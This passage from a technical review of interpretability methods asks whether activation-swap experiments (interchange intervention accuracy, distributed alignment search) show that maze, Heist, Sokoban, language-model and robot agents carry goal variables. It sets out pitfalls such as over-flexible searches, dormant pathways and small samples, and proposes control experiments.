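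Setting channel 121 to zero supports this. The test used 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 with the cheese in the bottom right corner, so going up was seldom useful. The edited mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% for the unmodified mouse. Only the edited mouse found it in 15.7% of mazes, and only the unmodified mouse did in 3.5%.

Channel 121 and the other direction channels therefore look like an action site, which goal-only pairs cannot distinguish from a goal variable. The eleven cheese channels would probably do better than the direction channels on mixed pairs, but no comparison has been published.

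### An agent with several targets

The maze network may also represent its goal in an unusually simple way because each maze has only one piece of cheese. In Heist, a game from the same Procgen collection as the mazes, the agent collects up to three keys (blue, green, then red) to open locks and reach a gem. In a policy network with five convolutional layers, trained on Heist by reinforcement learning, the same channels respond to all three keys and the gem, at different levels of activation.

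In a test maze with no locks and one object at the end of each of four arms, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of runs. These crude shifts changed the agent's target without destroying its ability to navigate.

The probable reason is that the network's activations are strongly negative at places the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects each object. A uniform increase makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, so the agent turns to a later target. Setting the activations in three arms to zero sent the agent into the remaining arm every time. The agent still avoided the zeroed arms when the objects changed places, so the negative activations seem to represent places more than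 particular keys.

The choice of target is easy to change, but a researcher looking by eye for a "green key channel" would not find one. In the terms of distributed alignment search, the uniform shift moves the layer along one direction with equal weight on every activation, so a search among single channels would miss it. The shift may work by imitating a later stage of the game, in which case it changes the agent's representation of progress rather than a goal variable. It also involves no source episode. To test whether the network has a variable for its current target, a researcher would copy activations into the base episode from a source episode where the agent is after the green key and the keys are in different places, then check whether the agent goes for the green key in the base episode.

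### The missing score

No one appears to have published an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a goal variable in a policy network trained by reinforcement learning. Arghal and colleagues swap activations between episodes with different goal locations, but their agent is a language model. The other studies of maze and puzzle agents use probes, deletions or direct edits.

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a different maze network, built so that they could analyse its weights directly. They trained probes to recognise when the cheese was on one particular square, using 4,000 mazes, half of which had it there. The probes were about 99% accurate in the main convolutional layers. When they separated a probe's weights into patterns across channels, the largest pattern accounted for 30% of the variance, and they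 needed 16 to reach 90%. If the network uses the same patterns as the probe, a site for the cheese's location might need many more than one or two directions. They also deleted parts of the network and measured how well the mouse still solved mazes, but they did not replace the cheese's location with another.

The nearest thing to an IIA is in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The study reports how often the agent acted as intended after an edit to its activations. The edit makes the smallest change that raises a probe's output to a chosen level α. For activations h and a probe with weights p, the new activations are

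h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

One of the probes identifies the next target, the square where the agent will put a box next, which is a goal location in much the same sense as the cheese's square. The table compares this probe with three others. The best-case figures are more lenient. For the direction of a box, for example, success means that the agent follows any one of the three alternative directions without getting the box stuck.

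| What the edit changed | Agent acted accordingly, average | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction in which a box will move | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Like IIA, these scores count an edit as successful only if the agent takes the intended action. But the new value comes from a probe and a strength setting rather than from an episode in which the agent had another target. The probe for the next target was also fairly inaccurate, so its weights may have been a poor guide to where the network stores the target. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 54.3%, compared with 86.4% for the direction of a box. The edits also covered only the current square of the box, target or agent, so activations at other squares could still encode the old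 plan.

This network may also have no separate variable for its next target. The planned movements of a box already imply where the box will end up, and edits to those movements were about ten times as effective. If it has none, even a perfect search for a goal location would find a part of the plan.

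## What have goal swaps shown in language-model and robot agents?

Researchers have swapped activations between episodes with different goals in a language model that navigates a text grid and in several networks that control robot arms. In the language model, swapping activations at one layer never changed the move, and swapping them at every layer was nearly equivalent to showing the model a different grid. The best evidence that a network acts on a goal location comes from three of the robot networks, where copying some activations sent the arm towards the new target.

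### A language model that reads the grid as text

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At each step, the model received instructions followed by a map of the whole grid, and replied with up, down, left or right. Each cell in the map was exactly one token, the unit of text that a language model processes.

The agent made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. It also sometimes moved towards objects that only resembled goals. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key. A high-level model of this agent might therefore need a second target, as the corner is for the mouse.

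A probe on the model's activations labelled 83–99% of goal cells correctly, depending on grid size, but it also labelled many neighbouring cells as the goal. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grids, compared with 82.5% on the maps that the probe decoded. However, about 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grids were optimal on the decoded maps. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since a slightly wrong map will make some suboptimal moves look optimal.

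The activations also changed as the model reasoned. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterward, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. A swap after reasoning is therefore more likely to copy a decision than a goal location.

### One layer or all of them

For the swaps, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which either the goal or the agent had moved. They kept a pair only if no move was optimal in both grids and the model chose an optimal move in each. They copied activations at four sites:

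- all the tokens of the grid
- only the tokens of the cells that differed
- the marker tokens just before the model starts to reason
- the marker tokens just after it finishes reasoning

Activations were swapped at each site in layer 7, 15 or 23 alone, or in all layers together, in both directions. Swapping a single layer never changed the move (0 of 456 runs), while swapping all layers always did. In a control where the optimal move was the same in both grids, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the swaps did not simply disrupt the model.

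The 456 runs are probably not independent tests. Four sites, three layers and two directions make 24 combinations, and 456 is 19 × 24, so the runs may come from as few as 19 pairs of grids. With 19 pairs, a count of zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an effect in up to about 15% of pairs.

According to the paper's appendix, the all-layer swaps always changed the move, but according to its main text, they had an effect only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the action. The two accounts agree if "always" refers only to those sites and the markers before the reasoning are the exception. An exception there would make sense, because a model whose markers have been swapped can still read the real grid while it reasons.

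Swapping the activations at the grid tokens in every layer is almost the same as replacing the grid in the input. Later tokens get information about the grid only from the activations at its tokens, which they read at every layer. If all of those activations come from the source episode, the later tokens get almost no information about the base grid. The instructions add none, because they are the same in both episodes. Swapping only the cells that differ has nearly the same effect, because the model recomputes every later token from the swapped ones. The result is therefore close to that of copying a complete layer, and it would hold even for a model with no goal variable. The swap also changed the chosen move when the episodes differed only in the agent's position, which should not happen if the swapped activations carried only the goal's location.

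A single-layer swap has the opposite problem, because it leaves other routes for the original information. If we swap the grid tokens at layer 15, later tokens have already received information about the real grid through earlier layers. If we swap the markers instead, later tokens can still attend to the grid directly. Swapping the grid tokens at layer 23 is a particularly weak test. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so if numbering starts from zero, layer 23 is the last, and no later layer can pass its output at the grid tokens to other tokens.

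The reasoning text may be another way for the original goal to affect the move despite the swap. The paper doesn't state whether the patched runs kept the text from the base episode or had the model write it again. Elsewhere, Arghal and colleagues note that such models have usually settled on a move by the end of their reasoning. If the base text was kept and ended with "so go right", a single-layer swap at the grid would have had to override that written conclusion. The all-layer swaps at the grid tokens succeeded, which is weak evidence that the model wrote new reasoning, since it would otherwise have had to contradict its own text every time.

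The reported result also shows only that the move changed. Excluding the base move leaves three moves, of which one or two are usually optimal in the source grid, so a model that switched to another move at random would pick an optimal one between one third and two thirds of the time. A more informative experiment would swap progressively smaller ranges of layers, have the model generate its reasoning again after each swap, and count how often the new move suits the source's goal. It would also give separate results for pairs where the goal moved and pairs where the agent moved, because swapping activations at a goal site should change the action only when the goal moved.

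### Scoring a movement instead of a choice

Robot policies output numbers, such as the angle of each joint over the next second or so. Two movements almost never match exactly, so calculating interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) requires a rule for what counts as a match. Most studies instead measure how much the movement changed, and the direction of the change matters as much as its size.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a score that takes direction into account. Let τ_o be the path of the robot's hand in the unpatched base episode, τ_patch its path after the swap, and τ_ref its path when the scene stays the same but the instruction asks for the other object. Each path is a long list of positions. The score is

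E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. E is 0 if the swap does not move the path towards the reference, and 1 if the swap moves the path all the way to it. The reference is the network's behaviour with a different goal in the base scene, so it plays the same role as the moved-goal run for the mouse.

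In a simplified example that counts only the hand's final position, the hand goes to an apple without the swap, and to a banana 20 cm to the right in the reference run. If the swap moves the hand 15 cm to the right, E is 0.75. E is still 0.75 if the hand also ends up 30 cm too high, because E measures only movement along the reference direction. To check for this, the researchers also measured the total displacement of the path, and found that the same layers had the largest effects.

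An average E is also ambiguous, because a value of 0.5 could mean that half the swaps sent the hand to the banana and the rest did nothing, or that every swap sent it to the empty space between the two objects. IIA would distinguish these cases if it counted a swap as a success only when the hand headed clearly for the new object. The paper defines a criterion of this kind but reports only averages of E.

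Many robot policies also start from random noise when they generate a movement, so the same input can produce different movements. Researchers therefore have to use the same noise in the runs they compare, or random differences may hide a small effect.

### Commands that change without following the new goal

In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Motus, a network that predicts a short video of the future together with the robot's next 16 commands. The scene contained a red, a blue and a green block, and the instruction asked for either the red or the blue one. The source and base episodes had the same scene but different instructions. Wherever the action part of the network read the base episode's activations for the predicted future, they replaced them with the source episode's, and left everything else unchanged.

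The direction of the effect is scored as the change in D_b − D_s, averaged over the 16 commands, where D_b is the distance from the hand to the base episode's target block and D_s is the distance to the source episode's. A positive score means that the planned movement shifted towards the source's target relative to the base's. The score can be positive even if the hand gets no closer to the source's target. For example, if the hand moves 1 cm further from the red block (the base's target) and its distance to the blue block (the source's target) stays the same, the score is +1 cm.

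The table gives the average change in the commands and the shift towards the source's target, with 95% intervals, over 80 runs from 20 starting scenes. "Understanding" is the paper's name for one group of activations in Motus, and "scaled" means the researchers adjusted the size of the replacement to match a reference.

| What changed | Commands (radians) | Shift towards source's target (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
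| The instruction itself | 0.096 | 2.529 (0.734 to 5.339) |
| Predicted future | 0.030 | 0.560 (−0.019 to 1.299) |
| Predicted future, scrambled and scaled | 0.003 | 0.048 (−0.041 to 0.162) |
| Current video | 0.007 | 0.157 (0.017 to 0.347) |
| "Understanding", scaled | 0.080 | 1.330 (−1.560 to 4.050) |

Replacing the predicted future changed the commands by 0.030 radians, or a little under two degrees. This was ten times as much as a scrambled replacement changed them, so the network's actions depend on these activations. But the interval for the shift includes zero, so the swap may not have moved the arm towards the new target. The last two rows show that a larger change in the commands doesn't necessarily mean a clearer shift towards the target. The "understanding" swap changed the commands more than ten times as much as the swap of the current video, but only the current-video swap had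 an interval entirely above zero, and its shift was less than a fifth of a millimetre.

A change in the action is much weaker evidence than a change towards the source episode's goal. Copying any activations that affect movement can change the action, including ones that encode grip or speed, but the action will shift towards the source episode's goal only if the copied activations carry something specific to that goal.

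Motus was also a poor candidate for the test, because the instruction had little effect on which block it touched. It followed both the red and the blue instruction in only 1 of 40 pairs with the same layout, and touched the same colour under both in 38. In the 77 cases where its predicted video showed a clear target, that target always matched the block the robot later touched, but it was the wrong block in 46. Only two swaps had clearly different targets in the predicted videos of the base and the source, so there was hardly any goal difference to transfer. Even changing the instruction itself shifted the movement by only 2.5 mm. π0.5, another robot policy in the same study, followed both instructions in 29 of 40 pairs, which makes it a better candidate for a goal swap.

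### Telling the target's location from the object's name

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* includes a version of π0.5 along with two other policies, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In each, a large network processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller one, the action expert, reads from its layers and produces the movement. The high-level model has a variable V for the layout, which gives the place of each object, and a variable S for the requested object. The target's location is then

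G = V(S)

The researchers photographed 13 pairs of objects, each in two layouts with left and right exchanged. Suppose that the base episode has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and asks for the apple. They used three kinds of source:

- **A:** The objects have changed places and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is still on the left.
- **B:** The scene is the same, but the instruction asks for the banana.
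- **C:** The objects have changed places and the instruction still asks for the apple, which is now on the right.

For each variable, the table shows where the arm should go in the base scene if the copied activations carry that variable, and where in the networks the researchers found that pattern.

| What the site carries | A | B | C | Where the pattern appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
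| Layout | right | left | right | image tokens, early layers |
| Requested object | right | right | left | the object's name, early layers |
| Target's location | left | right | right | text tokens, later layers |

In source C, the instruction is word for word the same in both episodes, yet copying the activations at its tokens in later layers redirected the arm. Those activations must therefore contain information derived from the images. In MolmoAct2, swapping activations at just four text tokens at layer 18 kept 89% of the effect of swapping them at all text tokens. One of the four was the object's name, but the others were a full stop and two uses of "the", which few people would have picked by eye. In π0.5, image tokens in the middle layers also carried the target's location, because that network's design lets image tokens attend to the instruction.

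The researchers also swapped what the action expert reads from each layer. Averaged over sources B and C, swapping the connection at layer 24 of 36 in MolmoBot moved the path more than halfway to the reference, and swapping three neighbouring connections moved it almost 70% of the way. The best three-connection swaps moved it over 70% of the way in π0.5 and over 40% in MolmoAct2. With source A, no such swap had an effect larger than 0.022 in either direction.

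The result for A alone could be misleading. These swaps copied every token at a connection, so the arm would also have kept going left if the connection carried the layout and the requested object separately. The researchers therefore swapped smaller groups of tokens inside the larger network, at the same layers. With source A, swapping the image tokens, the object's name or all the text moved the path by at most 0.05, while effects at those layers reached 0.42–0.88 with B and C. This is good evidence that the network has already combined the layout and the request by the time the action expert reads them.

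### A location or a planned movement

These comparisons do not show whether the activations encode a location or a movement. Because the arm started in the same position in every episode and each target was in one of two places, the results would be the same whether a site carried "the object on the right", "10 cm to the right of the hand" or the movement itself. The paper acknowledges that the activations may hold a movement plan instead of a coordinate. Mixed pairs could separate these possibilities if the hand started from a different place in the source episode, as in the 5 × 5 grid example.

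All of these swaps test only the start of an episode, when both objects are in view. The evidence for later stages, such as grasping, is less direct. The researchers trained a version of MolmoBot whose action expert could read only layers 23 to 25. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 complete simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. Two other versions had a shorter period of further training. The one restricted to layer 12 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the one restricted to layer 24 succeeded 44.5% of the time. The information available around layer 24 is therefore enough for whole tasks, although a retrained network may not store it in the same form as the original.

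*Not All Features Are Created Equal* uses whole-episode swaps in which the source has a different target object from the base, in either the same scene or a different one. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* reports that such swaps can redirect the robot towards the location of the source's task, but replaying the source's movements would take the arm to the same place. Replay is an especially plausible explanation where the two episodes had different numbers of tokens, because the researchers then overwrote only the 50 positions for the planned movement and left the image and instruction tokens unchanged.

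## When does a high score fail to show that the network uses a goal variable?

Suppose a search finds a site in the maze network where swapping activations sends the mouse in the predicted direction in 95% of pairs. If these are goal-only pairs, the site might carry the chosen action instead of the cheese's location. Mixed pairs can rule that out, but a high score on them can still mislead. The search may have been flexible enough to get the predicted action from any network, or the swap may work through activations that play no part in ordinary episodes. The score also measures only the final action, and it may come from too few pairs to be reliable.

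### A flexible enough search can fit any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) in effect rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of them and rotates back. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, so one could use any function that has an inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on this function, some choice of it gives a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for almost any network and any high-level model. The proof makes five assumptions:

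- The set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of images whose pixels have a finite number of values.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to give every high-level variable its own place.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs match those of the high-level model.

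The maze network probably comes close to meeting the first four conditions, and it meets the fifth to the extent that the fitted model predicts its actions.

The direct network, which turns the image into an action without computing the cheese's location, illustrates why the theorem holds. Its activations differ in every episode, so a sufficiently complicated function can identify the episode from them. The function can then write the cheese's square into one coordinate and the remaining information about the episode into the others. When it converts the mixed coordinates back into activations after a swap, the function can compute the path through the maze itself and choose activations that make the network output whatever move the high-level model predicts.

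Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions as small reversible neural networks. One of their tasks, which Geiger and colleagues had used to test DAS, was to compare two pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, but with the more flexible functions it was nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible functions reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

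They got similar results with language models. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads that two people were somewhere and one of them gave something away, then has to name the other as the recipient. Among the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. The flexible functions still fitted an algorithm for the task to the two smaller models, though less well, and these functions scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most flexible function had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training.

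The main argument for rotations is that they are too simple to find a path through a maze, so a high score should depend more on the network. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of rotations rose along with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they can't formally justify preferring rotations. In some cases a rotation scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations to researchers who have reason to believe the network encodes the variable linearly. Other researchers have to trade the function's accuracy against its complexity.

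The flexible functions worked on new sentences but failed when the test used names absent from training. A search can therefore succeed on new pairs even if it has memorised the variable's values, so the mouse's test needs held-out cheese squares as well as new mazes.

### Acting through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to explain a problem specific to rotations. Suppose the network's input x is the cheese's column in a straight corridor, and its output is the column the mouse heads for. The network computes three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ changes with the cheese's column but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ is 0 for every input, though changing it would affect the output.

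Now put the cheese in column 1 in the base and column 5 in the source, and swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two episodes differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. The swap spreads this difference over both, adding 2 to each:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The same happens for every other pair of columns, so IIA is 100%. But the new column reaches the output through h₂, a pathway that is dormant in every ordinary episode, while h₃ still holds the old column. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

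They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on indirect object identification. Each of its feed-forward blocks expands the activations into a wide hidden layer and then compresses them. Most directions in the wide layer have no effect on the compressed output, so a search can find many disconnected directions to combine with dormant ones. In one of these layers, swapping a single learned direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping the whole layer raised that preference by only 8%.

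The residual stream is the running total to which each block adds its output. Makelov and colleagues consider it safer because a direction in it is disconnected only if no later block uses it. They found a direction there that encodes the order of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's mechanism. They also argue that dormant pathways explain why editing a fact in a language model can work even in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

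Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly object to the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect an illusion. The test splits a direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that affects their output, then repeats the swap with only the second part. If the effect shrinks a lot, the direction counts as illusory. But in the tiny network, h₃ also fails this test, even though both sides consider it genuine. With 1 in the base and 5 in the source, the output after the reduced swap is 1.8 instead of 5.

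The same arithmetic gives 2.6 for the direction through the dormant pathway, so the test rates it above the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the remaining part to length 1, which gives 5 for both directions, so both pass. The reply seems right on this point, because the test can't distinguish the two cases even in the network meant to illustrate them.

Wu and colleagues also point out that IIA in the feed-forward layers was only 0–4.2%, although GPT-2 Small gets 91.6% of the examples right. They would have read such a score as a failure to find anything, but they would treat a direction of this kind that does work as a discovery about the network's structure. The tiny network can be described as computing x − x + x. The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ contributes x, the direction at right angles to it in the same plane contributes −x, and h₃ contributes the last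 x. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but their results suggest that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model contains such a cancelling pair, and they find it implausible that all of these are real mechanisms.

Whatever this effect is called, it matters for the goal test because IIA can be 100% while the activation that normally carries the goal stays the same. The low scores in GPT-2 Small rule this out for that model, but not for a policy network.

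### Activations that no maze produces

In the corridor network, the swap set h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that swaps often push activations outside their natural range. For example, a layer might have two activations whose natural values fill a disc of radius 1. One episode gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first activation from one episode with the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough pairs, some swap will leave the natural range unless that range is a box with its sides along the axes. The paper also measures such departures in real models, with boundless DAS and two other methods.

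Something similar probably happens in the maze network. If we swap the eleven cheese channels while other channels still encode the real cheese's location, later layers receive signals for cheese in two places. No training maze has two pieces of cheese, so the mouse's reaction may be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary mazes.

Some departures are harmless. Later layers may not use the unusual part of the activations, or they may use only the sign of a value. For example, if any positive value means "cheese to the right", replacing 0.2 with 0.9 makes no difference, even if 0.9 never occurs together with the other activations. A departure might also be harmless for the claim that a site controls the action, but it could matter for a claim about what an individual weight does.

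The harmful cases involve parts of the network that are normally inactive. In one of the paper's examples, a network classes an input as A if the sum of three units is above 0, and as B otherwise. Real A inputs turn on the first or the second unit, and no real input turns on the third. The researchers took a B input and added the average difference between A and B activations. The first two units stayed off, but the third rose to 0.5. The network therefore gave the predicted answer, "A", because of a unit that plays no part in classifying real inputs. When the researchers moved the altered activations to the nearest mixture of real A activations, the answer was no longer "A".

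Such a change can also look correct in one context and fail in another. In an extension of the example, a value from elsewhere in the network can push the answer to a third class, C. This value has to reach 1 to do so for real inputs, but only 0.75 for the altered input. A swap that works in small mazes could therefore fail in large ones, so the test pairs should cover many kinds of mazes.

The proposed remedy is an extra term in the training loss. For each swap, the researchers average the activations of real inputs that have the combination of variable values the swap is supposed to produce. If h* is this average and ĥ is the result of the swap, the loss becomes

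L = L_DAS + ε (½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two, and ε sets the strength of the extra term. For the mouse, the moved-goal run could supply h* directly, since it has the base's walls and mouse position and the source's cheese square.

On the price-range task that Wu and colleagues studied in Alpaca, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the extra term alone reduced the distance between the swapped and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 99.9%, versus 99.7% with ordinary DAS, and the learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training set. The researchers warn that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't exclude them. They showed the improvement on new classes only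 in small artificial networks.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare patching along each learned direction with patching the whole state at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there. The learned direction is one part of that state, yet patching it often changes the output more than patching the whole state does.

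Their explanation is a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a straight-line function of the activations. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit change in each activation. Replacing the whole state then changes the output by w·Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

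(w·d)(d·Δ)

These effects add up to w·Δ over a complete set of orthogonal directions. One direction's effect can therefore exceed w·Δ only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the whole state has an effect of 1. The last two of the three directions in the table form a complete set.

| Direction swapped | w·d | d·Δ | Effect |
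| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), along the change in the state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.92, 0.38), halfway between the change and the gradient | 1.31 | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| (−0.38, 0.92), at right angles to the halfway direction | 0.54 | −0.38 | −0.21 |

The halfway direction scores higher because it also moves the second activation, by 0.35, although that activation is the same in both episodes. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between the new gradient and the change has an effect of 0.5, again through the dormant pathway.

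DAS tends to select such directions because of its loss. The cross-entropy −log π(a*) keeps falling as the predicted action becomes more probable, even beyond the probability that the network gives it when the cheese really moves. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with this loss on the last state before the output in fourteen language models. The learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole input in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median ratio between the two effects was 1.6 to 3, depending on the model. When they changed the loss to target the effect of replacing the input, the learned direction's effect was typically within 3% of that target.

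Earlier in the networks, patching along the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. Testing on new pairs doesn't remove the excess effect, because the same shift can work for all inputs.

This can inflate IIA too. At about half of the locations with an excess, patching the learned direction was also significantly more accurate than patching the whole state, with a median accuracy of 33% versus 16%. When patching the whole state is already 100% accurate, accuracy cannot show the excess.

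Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check with three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or together with one other part of the layer, whichever gives the larger effect. Include a margin of error.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

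In language models, they also repeat the swap with the attention weights held fixed, because much of the excess comes from changes in attention. The maze network is convolutional, so this step doesn't apply to it.

For the mouse, the reference makes sense only on goal-only pairs, where it has the same effect as moving the cheese. Suppose moving the cheese raises the log-odds of "right" over "down" from −2 to 1, while the learned swap raises them to 4. Both count as successes under IIA, but the learned swap changes the log-odds twice as much as moving the cheese does.

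The check measures how large an effect is, not how the network produces it. In the corridor network, the swap through the dormant pathway has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, so it passes. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust changed the model's preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual state, so a ratio above 1 does not prove that the site is wrong.

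### What the final action leaves out

IIA compares only outputs. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, point out that even a perfect score doesn't certify an abstraction, because the intermediate variables may not behave as the high-level model specifies. In the fitted model of the mouse, the cheese's location determines the action through a target, T. If swapping the location works this way, the activations that carry T should also change to the values they have when the mouse really heads for the new square. If they still encode the old target, the swap must have changed the action in some other way.

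Méloux and colleagues built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, then deliberately broke each explanation and checked which of more than thirty measures detected the change. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished valid from broken explanations, and only if the interventions included variables that the explanation leaves out. Leaving a variable out implies that it doesn't matter, which must be tested separately. Their proposed measure, causal abstraction error, includes such a test. It distinguished valid from broken explanations in every system, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 interventions. But these systems came with known variables and hand-made translations between levels, which nobody has for a trained policy.

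The corresponding test for the mouse takes a goal-only pair and copies every activation in the layer except those at the site from the source episode into the base episode. If only the site carries the cheese's location, the mouse should keep its base action. If the mouse heads for the cheese's location in the source episode, other activations also carry the location, and a high-level model with a single site for the goal is incomplete.

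A narrow choice of pairs can hide a similar gap. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a formula of the form "(a and b) or c" is true. They found a site whose swaps matched the final answer with an IIA of about 78%. The site worked well mainly on inputs where "a and b" is false, so the answer is c. On those inputs, a site that carries only c looks as though it carries the whole answer. In the maze, a site that carries only the cheese's column would look like a complete goal variable if the correct turn at every tested junction depended on the column alone.

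### How many pairs does a score need?

Asiaee treats IIA as an estimate of the score that one would get from all possible pairs. For n independent pairs chosen in the same way, the estimate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the margin is 13.6 percentage points for 100 pairs and 4.3 points for 1,000. A margin of 2 points takes 4,612 pairs. A score of 90% on 100 pairs is therefore compatible with a true value of about 76%. This formula is cautious because it allows for any kind of score between 0 and 1. For scores that are simply right or wrong, an exact binomial calculation gives a range of 82% to 95%.

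These margins are valid only if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. A researcher who checks the score after every pair and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin, which a simple version of the adjusted formula puts at 9.5 points for 1,000 pairs. Asiaee also describes a method that adapts to how much the results vary. In his experiments, it needed a tenth to a thirtieth as many runs to confirm a high score.

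The pairs also have to be independent. A thousand pairs drawn from 20 mazes share walls and junctions, so they contain less information than a thousand pairs each drawn from a different maze.

Even when the margin is narrow, the score depends on how the researcher chose the swaps. Asiaee compressed an image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When he swapped each kept unit with probability 0.1, the compressed and original networks agreed in 99.0% of runs. With probability 0.5, they agreed in only 68.9%. A report on the mouse should therefore state how far apart the cheese squares were and how the researchers chose the mazes, because a site might work for small moves of the cheese and fail for large ones.

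### Controls for the goal test

Each of the five controls below can expose a high score that doesn't come from a goal variable.

| Control | Result that would cast doubt on a high score |
| --- | --- |
| Repeat the search on an untrained policy | The score is about as high as on the trained policy |
| Repeat the search with shuffled goal labels | The score is about as high as with the true labels |
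| Patch the whole layer on goal-only pairs | The learned swap has a much larger effect |
| Test on unseen cheese squares | The score drops to about the level of chance |
| Search a policy that has a known goal variable | The search misses the variable or scores equally well at wrong sites |

An untrained mouse rarely does what the high-level model predicts, so the usual filter on episodes would remove nearly every pair. The researcher therefore has to drop the filter for the first control and score the swaps only against the high-level model's prediction.

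A shuffled-label control assigns each cheese square a fixed, random partner square. The search must then send the mouse towards the partner of the square that holds the cheese in the source episode. Because the partners are random, we would not expect the network to store their locations. If the search still succeeds on the squares used in training, it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary targets, and only the difference between the true and shuffled scores is evidence for a goal variable.

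CausalGym is a benchmark of methods for locating variables in language models, and it includes control tasks with arbitrary labels. DAS clearly beats whole-state patching on the benchmark's main score. But when the score on the control tasks is subtracted, DAS has an advantage on the median task at only two of nine model sizes, both among the smallest. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that control tasks and untrained networks can correct the score for a whole task or a whole network, but not for a single site. Researchers still need whole-state patching at the site itself to correct that site's score.

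The policy with a known goal variable is a check on the search method. One could build it in two parts. The first part receives the whole image and outputs two numbers, the cheese's column and row. The second part receives these numbers and a copy of the image with the cheese removed, and chooses the action. The cheese's location can then affect the action only through the two numbers. To make the search realistic, one can use a random rotation to combine these numbers with unrelated activations. DAS should recover the two directions that encode the column and row, and score close to 100% on mixed pairs.

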